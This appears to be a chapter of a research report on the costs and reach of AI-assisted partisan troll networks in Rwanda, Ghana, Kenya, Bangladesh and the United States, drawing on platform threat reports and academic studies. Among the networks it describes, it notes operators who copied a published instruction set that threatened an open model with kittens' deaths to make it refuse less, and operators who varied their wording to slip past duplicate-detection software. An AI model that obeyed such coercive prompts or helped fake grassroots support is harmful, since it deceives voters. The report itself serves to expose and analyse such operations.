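Rwanda voted in July 2024 and Ghana in December. In both countries, people promoting the governing party used ChatGPT to write short political posts, many for X, and outsiders caught them before election day. The Oxford Internet Institute's inventory for 2020 listed cyber troops in both countries but put Ghana in its lowest tier of capacity. Rwanda's government already had lobbyists, PR firms and online trolls working for it at home and abroad. If AI helps weaker operators catch up, Ghana is the better place to look for the effect.

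### Rwanda before ChatGPT

President Paul Kagame has ruled Rwanda since 2000 and won over 98% of the vote in 2017. The authorities kept two of his strongest opponents off the ballot in 2024, so he had little to fear from voters. His government worries more about exiles, journalists and foreign governments, which accuse it of backing the M23 rebels in neighbouring Congo.

In May 2024, media outlets led by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation into how the government silences critics. One of its articles, *In the West and online, Rwanda’s influence machine keeps churning* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024), reports that Rwanda had hired at least a dozen PR firms and lobbyists in the United States and Britain. One of them, W2 Group, received $50,000 a month to improve the country's image. Staff at a British firm, Chelgate, reportedly harassed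 the journalist Michela Wrong on social media in 2021 and 2022 and wrote at least one Amazon review of her book. Chelgate denies ever setting up a social media site to defame her. Rueckert and Pfenniger also suspect that Team Jorge, an Israeli group that sells election interference, ran a hashtag campaign against Rwandan exiles in 2023. Their evidence is circumstantial, mainly that the campaign used some of the same pay-to-publish websites as Team Jorge's earlier work.

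Inside Rwanda, officials recruited people with favours, according to Samuel Baker Byansi, a journalist who fled in 2022. He says in Progressive International's *Hybrid Repression* (2026) that a police intelligence officer got him out of paying five million francs (roughly $5,000) in tax on his first car, and that he then couldn't refuse when the same officer asked him to talk about someone online. The officials also wanted him to stay credible as a journalist so that people would believe him when he defended them. At the 12 cents a post in the earlier worked example, $5,000 would buy about 40,000 AI-drafted tweets, but none would come from a reporter whom readers already trusted.

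### 464 accounts and 650,000 messages

When Forbidden Stories published its investigation, hundreds of X accounts flooded the hashtag #RwandaClassified with praise for the government and attacks on the reporters. In *Old Despots, New Tricks*, Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024), three of the Clemson University researchers who studied DCWeekly, identified at least 464 accounts in the network that had posted over 650,000 messages since January.

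According to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), 52% of the content dealt with the conflict in Congo, 16% attacked Kagame's critics, and the rest praised his record. The hashtag #DisarmFDLR, which refers to a Hutu militia in Congo founded by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, appeared in more than 145,000 posts, over a fifth of the total. Seven of the 20 most used hashtags accused Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi. The accounts turned to election slogans only in the last weeks before the vote, in which Kagame was re-elected.

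Clemson published its findings on 20 June, so the messages cover at most 172 days. Each account posted about 1,400 on average, or eight a day. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reports that the accounts posted mostly during working hours and less at weekends. If they had posted only on weekdays, the average would be eleven a day. The number of accounts grew during the year, so the rate per active account was higher, perhaps 20 or more a day. The Serbian ruling party's accounts posted about seven times a day in 2018 and 2019 without AI, although most of their tweets were retweets.

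Troll farms set quotas per person, not per account, so a fairer comparison uses the roughly 5,200 messages that the whole network posted each weekday. Posting that many would take about 105 people at the Internet Research Agency's quota of 50 tweets a shift, or 26 at Cyber Front Z's quota of 200 comments. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran the 464 accounts. Africa Confidential reports that most of the posters used private accounts, apparently during their day jobs. If each person had one account, posting eleven messages a day would take a few minutes and hardly require a language model. If 40 people ran all the accounts, each had to post about 130 messages a day, and a language model would have saved them a lot of writing.

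The accounts also posted in bursts that the average doesn't show. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes accounts that posted hundreds of tweets an hour. Nobody can write at that rate, but a person or a simple program can reach it by pasting from a prepared list.

It is also unclear how many of the 650,000 messages ChatGPT wrote. VOA's account implies that AI was involved in all of them. OpenAI, which could check its own records against posts on X, put the network's output "at least in the thousands". Clemson counted everything the accounts posted, while OpenAI counted what it could tie to the ChatGPT users it banned. Some of the other messages may be retweets, copied text or the work of another model. OpenAI's figure is a minimum, but it is too far below 650,000 to support the claim that ChatGPT wrote nearly all the messages.

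Even on the generous assumption that it did, the savings are small compared with Rwanda's other spending. In the earlier worked example, which had a campaign of this size and a writer earning $4 an hour, the LLM saved $182,000. That is less than four months of W2 Group's fee, and the savings would be smaller still if Rwandan operators earn less than $4 an hour or if the people posting during their day jobs got no extra pay.

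### More posts or different wording

Wack thinks generative AI let the network produce more messages and vary them more. In *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024), an article for The Conversation, he argues that producing so much without AI would have taken more people, money and time. That is plausible, but the Clemson data start in January 2024, so unlike the DCWeekly data, they include no earlier period for comparison.

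There is better evidence that AI made the posts more varied. Wack writes that researchers caught most earlier networks in the region by finding copied and pasted text, but the pro-Kagame accounts rarely copied text word for word. Their messages made the same point with a similar structure and slightly different wording, and nearly always ended in a hashtag. One account left in ChatGPT's introduction, which began "Sure, here are 50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", the ruling party's name, showing that whoever posted the text had not read it. That single prompt had produced an Internet Research Agency employee's quota for a whole shift.

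According to Africa Confidential, X has software that flags identical posts, and before LLMs were common it regularly removed large batches of government talking points. Posts that express the same sentiment in different words are less likely to trigger the software, so varied wording could be valuable.

This protection weakens as the number of posts grows. OpenAI points out that a short message on a fixed theme can be worded in only so many ways. The number of pairs of posts also grows much faster than the number of posts. Suppose that any two posts on a theme have a one in 10,000 chance of being near-duplicates. Fifty posts form 1,225 pairs, so there will probably be no match. A thousand posts form nearly 500,000 pairs, so an investigator can expect about 50 matches. An operator who uses AI to post 20 times as much therefore leaves about 400 times as many near-duplicate pairs. Prompting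 for different characters and styles would lower the odds of a match, but nothing suggests that the Rwandan operators tried this.

It is unclear whether varied wording kept X from removing the accounts. Nearly all of them were still active in early July, two weeks after Clemson exposed them. The wording may have got past X's software, or X may not have been removing much. The second explanation fits better, because OpenAI also saw the same tweet on many accounts, and such accounts should have been easy to catch.

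Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI found no posts with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and many had none. The network's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten trends on X in Rwanda, but other accounts used them too. Engagement is probably the wrong measure for the network's response to the Forbidden Stories investigation. *Rwanda Classified* (Hervada, 2025) reports that the 464 accounts produced 44% of all tweets containing #RwandaClassified in the days after publication. Wack told Hervada that the apparent aim was to discredit the investigation and make the relevant information harder to find. Filling almost half of a hashtag might do that even if nobody likes the posts. How well this worked depends on how X ranked the posts, since a reader who sorts by popularity would rarely see tweets with no likes.

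### After the bans

OpenAI banned the original ChatGPT accounts and then new ones that produced similar content. By February 2025 the network was busier than it had been for some time. Rebels backed by Rwandan troops had just seized Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, and its accounts were calling for sanctions against Congo. Hervada found that one of them, Amahoro66, had posted 40 tweets on the subject in 11 minutes. Clemson had already named this account in 2024, and its profile picture was an Algerian actress's Instagram photo with an altered face.

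The operators had not become much more careful. Some tweets still began with a number left over from an AI-generated list, and dozens of identical posts appeared within hours or minutes of each other. Another account identified in 2024 attacked South Africa's president with pictures from Grok, the AI model built into X, so the operators did not depend entirely on OpenAI. The ban may have slowed them down, but X had left the exposed accounts in place, and these were more valuable to them than the ChatGPT logins.

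Customers on the other side of the Congo conflict could buy something similar. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) traces about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used the AI model Claude to write and rewrite articles. Of the 8,913 articles, 318 dealt with Congo and mostly supported its government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, though it is under 4% of the articles. There is better evidence for the focus in the network's audience, since most of the early fake followers had ties to Congo and the Congo page was shared more than any other. Anthropic found no sign that a government directed the work and could not confirm who paid for it.

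### "Empowering Ghana"

Ghana's election was competitive. Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia of the governing New Patriotic Party (NPP) ran against former president John Mahama of the National Democratic Congress. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts supporting Bawumia before the vote. It linked them to DigitSol, a commercial firm with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

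The operation centred on a website for a supposed youth initiative called Empowering Ghana. The operators used ChatGPT to write the site's articles and many of the initiative's posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp. The articles were only about Ghana, but the site's contact page gave a street address in Australia and a phone number that appeared not to work.

The operators also used it to fake public reaction, asking for 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies. A single account on Instagram or X would then post all 30 under an Empowering Ghana post. Many of the Instagram posts had between 30 and 32 comments, all in favour of Bawumia. OpenAI concluded that real people had probably written no more than two of the comments on most of these posts.

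The followers looked just as doubtful. The Instagram account had about 900,000, but according to Instagram's transparency information, 54% of them also followed a single account about Australian legislation. It is unlikely that nearly half a million people interested in Ghanaian politics would follow that account. Without them, the Instagram account would still have about 414,000 followers, or about 270 times as many as the 1,535 on X. OpenAI cannot prove that anyone bought the followers, but no ordinary explanation comes to mind. Empowering Ghana's tweets typically got a handful to a few dozen reactions. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, the same as Operation "High Five" in the Philippines.

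### 171 accounts on X

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, found a separate network of 171 fake X accounts supporting the same candidate. The accounts were using ChatGPT to praise the NPP and demean its rival, according to *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024). Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana’s election* (2024) reported that they posted "often ten or more times per day", usually between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Some posts called Mahama a drunkard, which he denies.

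NewsGuard did not name anyone behind the accounts. OpenAI did not mention the accounts in its report on DigitSol, and neither organization published evidence connecting the two operations. Their support for the same candidate and use of ChatGPT are weak evidence of a common owner, particularly since ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot.

The evidence that ChatGPT wrote the posts is also less direct than in DigitSol's case, where OpenAI had the prompts. NewsGuard ran 171 posts, apparently one from each account, through a detection tool from Pangram Labs, which rated AI authorship highly likely for every account. A single tweet contains little text for such a tool to analyze. The regular schedule and matching style are probably better evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, though they don't show which model wrote the posts.

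If each of the 171 accounts posted ten times a day, the network would have produced about 1,700 posts a day, the daily quota of 34 people at the Internet Research Agency or nine at Cyber Front Z. Most of its likes and reposts came from its own accounts. Dimitriadis told Rest of World that the network introduced nothing new into Ghanaian politics, because its hashtags and talking points were already popular, and that its effect was very hard to separate from that of the thousands of other accounts using the same hashtags. The operators may have bought or repurposed old accounts, since one was named "Netflix Series&Movies". When Rest of World published its article, X had suspended two of the 171 accounts and restricted two more.

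Neither network was well placed to reach most Ghanaians. WhatsApp has 10.1 million users in Ghana and Facebook 7.4 million, according to Global Voices' *Combating disinformation ahead of Ghana's December elections* (2024). Empowering Ghana had accounts on both, but the AI comments OpenAI describes were on Instagram and X, and all of NewsGuard's accounts were on X. Bawumia lost the election on 7 December and conceded to Mahama, as PolitiFact reported. Empowering Ghana stopped posting the next day. With so little engagement, there is no reason to think that either network won Bawumia votes, though his defeat alone doesn't show this, since a losing campaign can still gain votes from its propaganda.

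### What the client can check

DigitSol's 30 comments are a poor way to influence voters, because anyone who opened them would see one account, sometimes without a profile picture, praising the same policy 30 times. But they work well on someone who looks only at the comment count. The most obvious such person is a client, though the count could also affect how Instagram ranks the post. OpenAI did not identify a client or see any report that DigitSol sent to one.

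A politician who hires a firm to run fake accounts has trouble checking its work, because he can't easily ask voters whether they have seen his secret campaign. He relies on the firm's figures instead. If the firm also controls the accounts that like, follow and comment, it can produce those figures itself.

Suppose a candidate pays a firm $5,000 a month for 3,000 supportive comments. If the firm advertises the posts to get comments from real people, at $1 each, it keeps $2,000. If staff write the comments by hand at 40 cents each, it keeps $3,800. With an LLM at 12 cents each, it keeps $4,640. The candidate's monthly report shows 3,000 comments in all three cases, but the campaign reached people only in the first. The LLM raises the firm's reward for cheating from $1,800 to $2,640 a month, with no benefit to the candidate.

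The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. Faking was possible before ChatGPT, and buying followers does not require a language model. But thirty identical comments would look suspicious even to a careless client, and writing thirty different ones used to take someone an hour or more. People usually object to unreviewed AI text because a bad post might embarrass the client, but that objection hardly applies when nobody is meant to read the comments closely. Competition may make the problem worse. In the example, a firm that pays for real reach can't charge less than $3,000, while one that fakes everything can profitably offer the same report for $1,000. A client who can't tell them apart will tend to choose the cheaper one.

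Some clients know that they are buying fake numbers. Anthropic found that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, had used Claude to build a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform's dashboard let a user set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic does not say who made the request or whether the prime minister knew of it. A politician who pays for artificial views to look popular gets what he ordered. But the dashboard also reported results, with figures in the millions for one senior official, and Anthropic could not verify any of them. A buyer would not be able to verify them either.

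OpenAI's checks on Empowering Ghana relied mostly on public information, so a suspicious client could repeat them. Comparing the 900,000 followers on Instagram with the 1,535 on X takes a minute. But the person best placed to do this is often the campaign manager who hired the firm, and who also looks good when the figures are impressive.

### Kenya's hired hashtags

When young Kenyans protested against a tax bill in June 2024, a network of X accounts began pushing hashtags in support of President William Ruto. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* links at least 29 of the accounts to Twiva, a marketing firm through which influencers advertise products for small businesses. Some of the accounts had also promoted a supermarket chain or a brand of flour. Not every account that used the hashtags took part in Twiva's campaigns, and Twiva did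 not answer DFRLab's questions.

The network used AI to make pictures, such as protesters waving Russian flags, and some profile photos. Most of its text was copied and pasted between accounts. Seven accounts posted the same thread, word for word, within three minutes. Its hashtags typically lasted about two days, and the protesters' hashtags got far more engagement.

In Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025), a man who runs such campaigns said he belonged to a network of about 20 people who earned 25,000 to 50,000 shillings a day, or $190 to $390, for getting pro-government messages into Kenya's top trends on X. Amnesty doesn't make clear whether each person earned this amount or the whole network shared it. A day's campaign costs $3,800 to $7,800 if each person earned it, but if they shared it, each earned $10 to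 $20. Either way, the client is paying for people with accounts who will all post at the right moment. They didn't need an LLM to change #RutoMustGo into #RutoMustGoOn, one of their counter-hashtags. Kenya's interior minister responded that the government does not sanction harassment.

Two years later, a Kenyan operator was using Claude to write tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise. The operator supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and used the same template, word for word, for retail brands. Anthropic banned the account, put the campaign in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale and concluded that it had reached no real people. It considers the operator plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government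 was involved.

### Old operators with a new tool

Rwanda is the easier case because people aligned with its government had harassed critics online for years before ChatGPT, and Byansi was one of their regular targets. Wack attributes the leftover prompts to the inexperience of those involved, which may mean that they were new to AI but does not mean that the operation was new.

Ghana looks more promising because DigitSol had no public record of such work before 2024, but both of the country's main parties were organizing online supporters well before then. In 2019 the University of Exeter's *Social Media, Cyber Battalions, and Political Mobilisation in Ghana* drew on more than 70 interviews and focus groups and a survey of 1,600 people. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline summarized its findings by saying that the parties were building "battalions of social media armies". Much of this organizing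 took place on WhatsApp. Fisher, Gadjanova and Hitchen compared Ghana with Nigeria and found that parties with stronger institutions build formal hierarchies on the platform. The inventory's low rating for Ghana may therefore reflect what outsiders could see more than what the parties could do.

DigitSol didn't need AI to take part either. Its articles and comments were in English, Ghana's official language, and at Cyber Front Z's pace one person could write 30 comments in just over an hour. NewsGuard described DigitSol's 171 accounts as apparently the first secretly partisan network to use AI in a Ghanaian election. The use of AI may have been new, but nobody knows who ran the accounts, so they aren't evidence that anyone new had entered the business.

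A case from Bangladesh in the same Anthropic report is a better candidate. One person in a rural district used Claude to invent at least 300 news stories supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. One program turned the stories into audio and video, and another scheduled videos on YouTube months ahead. Without AI, one person could hardly have written, voiced and scheduled so much. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved and no evidence that the videos had spread beyond the channels that posted them.

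## The United States, from 2020 to the 2026 midterms

American political groups were paying people to post for them well before ChatGPT. The staff, pay and output of two such efforts in 2020 are well documented, largely because the posters or their relatives talked to reporters. The AI-assisted networks that appeared from 2024 needed far fewer people, and researchers have not been able to identify who ran them.

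### Teenagers in Arizona

In the summer of 2020, young people around Phoenix, some of them minors, posted thousands of replies to news stories, praising President Donald Trump and casting doubt on postal voting. They worked for Rally Forge, a marketing firm whose client was Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA. Turning Point Action was legally separate from the Republican Party and Trump's campaign, so the case fits the definition of a partisan troll operation only loosely. Turning Point Action's field director called the work "sincere political activism" by real people. Many of the young people may have believed what they posted, but they didn't disclose that they were paid, and some used false names.

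The Washington Post uncovered the work in a story that the Daily Herald ran as *Pro-Trump group pays teens to post online*. The teenagers copied lines from a shared online document and changed the beginning and end of each one. They used each line only a limited number of times so that the platforms' software wouldn't catch them. They were contractors paid by the hour, and relatives of one boy said he could earn bonuses if his posts got more engagement. The father of two others said they didn't earn "horrible money" but weren't making minimum wage either, so the rate is unclear.

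An analyst working for the Post counted 4,401 tweets with identical content from about two dozen accounts over the summer, or roughly 180 per account. The count leaves out reworded tweets and everything on Facebook and Instagram, so the true total was higher.

Turning Point Action paid Rally Forge $221,349 in 2020, up to early October. If the teenagers earned $15 an hour and spent a minute on each post, a post cost 25 cents and the 4,401 tweets cost about $1,100. Even if the real output was ten times as large, the posting would have cost only about 5% of that total. The rest presumably paid for management, advertising and the firm's other work for the group. An LLM could have reworded the posts, but would have saved Turning Point Action very little.

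Rally Forge also worked for the Inclusive Conservation Group, a pro-hunting organization. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020) examines 37 of the firm's Twitter accounts, which sent 8,275 tweets between July 2018 and June 2020. About 87% were replies. One employee at the Internet Research Agency could have written all 8,275 in 166 shifts. The accounts stopped tweeting on June 29, 2020, so they can't have posted most of that summer's pro-Trump tweets.

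These accounts had posed as conservatives and left-wingers during the 2018 midterms, stopped posting that December, and returned in July 2019 to defend trophy hunting. One had posed as a democratic socialist who wanted to abolish the Second Amendment. Reusing the accounts saved the firm from building new ones, although the comments drew little response.

Rally Forge was also using AI-generated faces for some of its profile photos by June 2020. The Stanford researchers traced several of them to a website that gives away computer-generated portraits.

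Facebook said its progress in catching fake accounts had pushed the operation towards "thinly veiled personas", duplicate accounts under slight variations of the teenagers' real names. The human staff so supplied accounts that were harder to detect, as well as text. Twitter suspended at least 20 accounts when the Post first asked about them. By October it had removed several hundred, and it then suspended 262 more, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2020). Facebook banned Rally Forge but didn't punish Turning Point USA, because it couldn't tell how much the group's leaders knew.

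Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2020) gives a final count of 202 Facebook accounts, 54 Pages and 76 Instagram accounts removed. About 372,500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The removed accounts and Pages had bought nearly $1 million of advertising, over four times what Turning Point Action paid the firm that year. The Stanford researchers list political ads for four Pages, which spent only about $69,000 between May 2018 and September 2020, so much of the total probably went to earlier or non-political ads.

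### Bloomberg's reluctant organizers

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, took a more open approach in the 2020 Democratic primary. His campaign was hiring more than 500 "deputy field organizers" in California at $2,500 a month to text their friends and post in his support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Please disregard, vote for Bernie’* (2020). Fortune (2020) puts their hours at 20 to 30, presumably a week, which comes to $19 to $29 an hour, at least three times the average wage Musser estimated for the Internet Research Agency.

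The program cost about $1.25 million a month, less than 1% of what the campaign was spending. The campaign supplied ready-made posts, and its training materials told organizers to change any text that didn't sound like them. Many pasted the posts unchanged. In one week in February, the 396 people on an internal spreadsheet were supposed to complete 39,000 actions in an app for texting contacts and sharing posts. They completed 6% of them, or about six each.

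The campaign already gave its organizers free text, so a lack of text was not what held them back. Four of the five organizers interviewed for the paper had taken the job mainly for the money, and some of their messages were half-hearted. One sent a friend the campaign's message praising Bloomberg and followed it with "Please disregard, vote Bernie or Warren." Many had fewer than 20 followers on Twitter. An LLM could have made the posts less stiff but could not have increased the organizers' enthusiasm.

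Twitter suspended 70 pro-Bloomberg accounts for posting identical messages, though some may have belonged to unpaid supporters. The campaign told CNN (2020) that it asked all organizers to identify themselves as working for Bloomberg, but the Los Angeles Times found many who apparently hadn't. Unlike those who campaigned openly, organizers who didn't identify themselves were doing much the same as the teenagers in Arizona, for higher pay.

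### The 686 accounts

Four years later, the Clemson researchers who had studied DCWeekly found a network that did this kind of work with hardly any people. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 X accounts that used LLMs to support Trump and other Republicans. The accounts had sent more than 130,000 posts, all replies to real users.

Linvill and Warren don't explain how they found the first account. Researchers mostly discover such networks by coming across a bot by chance or getting a tip, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). The accounts were recognizable as a group because they had European-sounding names and conservative profile pictures, wrote only replies, never responded when someone answered them, and switched to the same candidates at the same times.

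The accounts also revealed that they were using AI. On May 7, 2024, one replied to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and introduced itself as an AI model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators moved to Dolphin, an open model whose developer had tuned it to refuse fewer requests. Posts often named Dolphin as their author, and some included notes about its instructions, such as one explaining that a tweet took a right-wing view because the user had asked for it. Others mentioned saving kittens, evidently because the operators had copied a set of instructions published by Dolphin's developer that threatened the model with the death of kittens if it disobeyed.

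*Digital Yard Signs* gives two starting dates, March 2024 in its list of findings and January 23 in the body. Axios also says January. The exact date is more believable, and "March" may be a mistake. Each account posted about 190 times in total, an average of less than once a day from either date. But accounts joined steadily through the year, so a typical account probably posted once or twice a day while it was active.

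The whole network averaged about 520 posts a day, counting from January. Ten people could write that many at the Internet Research Agency's quota for Twitter staff, and three at Cyber Front Z's, so the volume is unremarkable. Many of the posts were harmless chatter about hockey and baseball, probably to make the accounts look real. Cyabra told Fortune (2023) that three much larger pro-Trump networks might contain hundreds of thousands of accounts, though Cyabra sells tools for detecting such accounts. Those networks were created in batches between April and November 2022, before ChatGPT could have played any part.

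AI reduced the cost of labor. At $15 an hour and ten replies an hour, Americans would have cost $195,000 to write 130,000 posts. Teenagers pasting lines from a shared document, at the 25 cents a post assumed for Rally Forge, would have cost about $32,500, but their lines would not have fitted the posts they answered. Running the model would have cost about $3,100 even at 2.4 cents a post, the top of Musser's range. The leaks suggest that nobody read the posts before they went out, so the operator probably paid no reviewers. The two labor figures are estimates of what the operator would have spent without AI, though it might not have bothered to post at all.

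### Borrowed audiences

The accounts averaged 24 followers each, most of them apparently fake. By mid-September the network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. But replies appear under other people's posts, so a typical one still got several dozen views. At about 35 views each, the network would have received around 4.5 million views without buying ads or building a following.

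The network also seems to have had very little trouble with X removing its accounts. Linvill and Warren searched archived data for earlier accounts that X might have suspended and found none. X removed many of the 686 accounts only after NBC News asked about them, according to Adnkronos' *Report, 'X invaded for months by army of pro-Republican bots'* (2024). A network that X leaves alone for eight months doesn't need to replace accounts, so cheaper writing reduces its total cost much more than it would for an operator who keeps losing them.

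None of this shows that the replies changed anyone's vote. The network took sides in two Republican primaries, backing Frank LaRose for the Senate in Ohio and Blake Masters for the House in Arizona, and both lost. It sent about 1,200 posts on the first race and 2,800 on the second, a tiny share of what voters in either state would have seen about the candidates.

### One person or a firm

Linvill and Warren thought the operation was too large, too carefully designed and too technically skilled to be the work of a lone enthusiast. They also thought its targets didn't look like a foreign government's choices. The operation had intervened in primaries, opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and supported a voter identification law in North Carolina. They concluded that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely". Axios reported, a bit more strongly, that the researchers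 believed the operators were likely acting for a domestic political group. Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

A network's size is weaker evidence of a group behind it than it used to be. Choosing a name, a picture and a matching banner for an account might take ten minutes. At that rate, one person could set up 686 accounts in about 114 hours, or about three working weeks, spread over eight months. The software would take skill, but many individuals have that skill.

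Just before the 2024 election, the researcher Elise Thomas found another network that raised the same doubt. It had at least several dozen pro-Trump accounts, some of which announced that they were OpenAI models or argued with themselves. Thomas said it could be the work of a group or "just one person", according to DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). She expected generative AI to make attribution less certain in general.

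The argument from the targets is stronger. A hobbyist who loves Trump has little reason to spend March on LaRose, May on a WHO treaty, and parts of the spring and summer on North Carolina's voting law. These targets look more like a consultant's client list. This is still a guess, because a politically obsessive hobbyist could also have odd interests.

The accounts had almost no audience and sold nothing, so it is unlikely that they were run to make money from a partisan audience. Whoever ran them probably wanted political influence or was being paid by someone who did.

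### Supporting the administration in 2025

In August 2025, Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) described at least 400 X accounts that praised officials of Trump's second administration, including press secretary Karoline Leavitt and health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. "PromptPasta" is Alethea's word for copypasta that an LLM has reworded for each account. The network first posted shortly before the 2024 election. Like the 686 accounts, it wrote only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post.

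Over 90 days the network averaged 390 posts a day, about one per account. Two people meeting Cyber Front Z's quota could have written that many. It posted mostly on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, which might mean someone in the Americas was running it, although anyone can schedule software to post during those hours. Alethea found one post containing an error message and got Google's Gemini to reproduce the message word for word, so Gemini may have written some of the posts.

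This network also shows what an operator risks by leaving an LLM unsupervised. In July 2025 the Justice Department said it would not release the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's "client list", which many Trump supporters had been waiting for. A cluster of about 140 accounts then split, some defending the decision and others accusing Trump of lying. Earlier in the year the network had both praised and attacked the television host Rachel Maddow, sometimes from the same account. Posts misspelled Leavitt's first name and used the hashtag #Trump2021.

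Alethea's explanation is that the models matched the mood of the people they replied to. A client who paid for loyal support would presumably complain about attacks on the president, so either nobody was paying for the network or nobody was checking its posts. Human staff have to be paid every month, which gives their employer a reason to check their work. An automated network costs so little that its owner might leave it running without much supervision.

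The volunteer bot-tracking group antibot4navalny studied a network of more than 1,360 accounts with the same politics. According to The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration*, about 80% of the accounts were created in September and October 2024, and a quarter of the posts appeared faster than a person could have typed them. The Insider credits Clemson and Alethea with first detecting the network, so it probably overlaps with Alethea's 400 accounts.

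The Insider says that the network "received 123,000 replies", with 4.7 million views, but the network more likely sent those replies. Alethea's rate of 390 posts a day would produce about 119,000 in ten months, and 123,000 replies from real people would be an extraordinary response to accounts like these. If the network did send them, each account posted about 90 times and each post got about 38 views. If an ad on X cost $5 per thousand views, the same number of views would have cost $23,500, and readers probably give more attention to an ad than to a stranger's reply. Nearly half of the posts got likes or comments, a far better result than in 2024, but The Insider doesn't say how many of those likes and comments came from real people.

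The volunteers went beyond their evidence when they concluded that the United States had become one of the first G7 countries to use bots at home between elections. The posts supported the government's agenda, but nothing published shows that the government or the Republican Party was involved. The network also praised LaRose, whom the 686 accounts had backed, and most of its accounts appeared around the time Clemson exposed the 686. The same operator may have started again, although two unrelated networks could easily support the same Ohio Republican.

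### Invented Trump supporters on TikTok

In 2026, The New York Times counted at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing AI-generated videos of attractive young Trump fans, according to The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, which republished the story. In one video, a blonde at a racetrack tells viewers that if they support Trump, they have just made a friend. In others, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court say the same thing. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some videos had more than 500,000 views. Trump shared a post featuring one of the women.

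Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, which makes synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimated that each video cost $1 to $3 to generate. One account had posted 37 videos since early February. If all 304 accounts had posted as many, they would have made about 11,000 videos for $11,000 to $34,000.

Human creators charged more than that in the same year. The campaign of Tom Steyer, a billionaire Democrat running for governor of California, paid an agency more than $870,000 to recruit people to make videos about him. The agency first offered creators $10 a video and later $1,000 a month, according to CalMatters' *Can you trust that post about Tom Steyer?*. AI would cut the $10 fee by 70 to 90%. But $870,000 was under half a percent of the nearly $200 million Steyer had put into the race, so cheaper videos would have barely changed his budget.

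The Steyer campaign also paid for reach. It paid one creator $10,000 for a single video and another, who had 14.3 million TikTok followers, $100,000. By contrast, one woman who made 34 videos in ten days, on accounts with fewer than two dozen followers, never got more than 1,100 views. The campaign said its contracts required creators to disclose the payments, but some didn't, and California regulators opened an investigation into one video.

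Doublespeed makes a much bigger claim on its website, that one person can now do what used to take a 30-person team and $40,000, at a tenth of the cost. This is marketing, and the company doesn't say how many videos the team made, over what period, or what the remaining $4,000 covers. At Lakhani's own prices, $4,000 would buy at least 1,300 videos, with nothing left for the person's wages or for the banks of smartphones Doublespeed runs to post its content. The claim may well be true of some advertising campaigns, but it is no basis for estimating the costs of a troll operation. Lakhani said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all asked for Doublespeed's services, that the company had turned them down, and that other companies were taking such contracts.

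TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and said it found "zero indication of covert influence operations", only spammers trying to attract engagement. TikTok has an interest in that answer and can't see private payments between a client and a contractor, but it is probably right about most of the accounts. Many posted in poor English, with misspellings such as "presidont", asked viewers to follow them, and praised Trump in general terms. A campaign consultant would want them to mention a candidate or a voting date, while someone who makes money from a partisan audience only needs viewers to keep watching.

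The two kinds of operator can swap roles. The owner of an account that gathers 50,000 Trump supporters for profit could later sell it or rent it to a campaign. The Clemson accounts, with two dozen followers each, had no such value. The useful economic distinction is who pays, which is the client in a partisan operation and the platform, an advertiser or the viewers in a for-profit one.

### What the midterms added

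By the midterms on November 3, 2026, campaigns were using AI quite openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought the new figure was almost certainly too low. Better detection may explain some of the growth, but not an increase this large.

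The $137 million averages more than $600,000 an ad, most of which presumably paid for showing the ad to people, so the total is weak evidence of how much AI saved on making the ads. It is also not evidence about troll operations, because the ads, though misleading, were run openly. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

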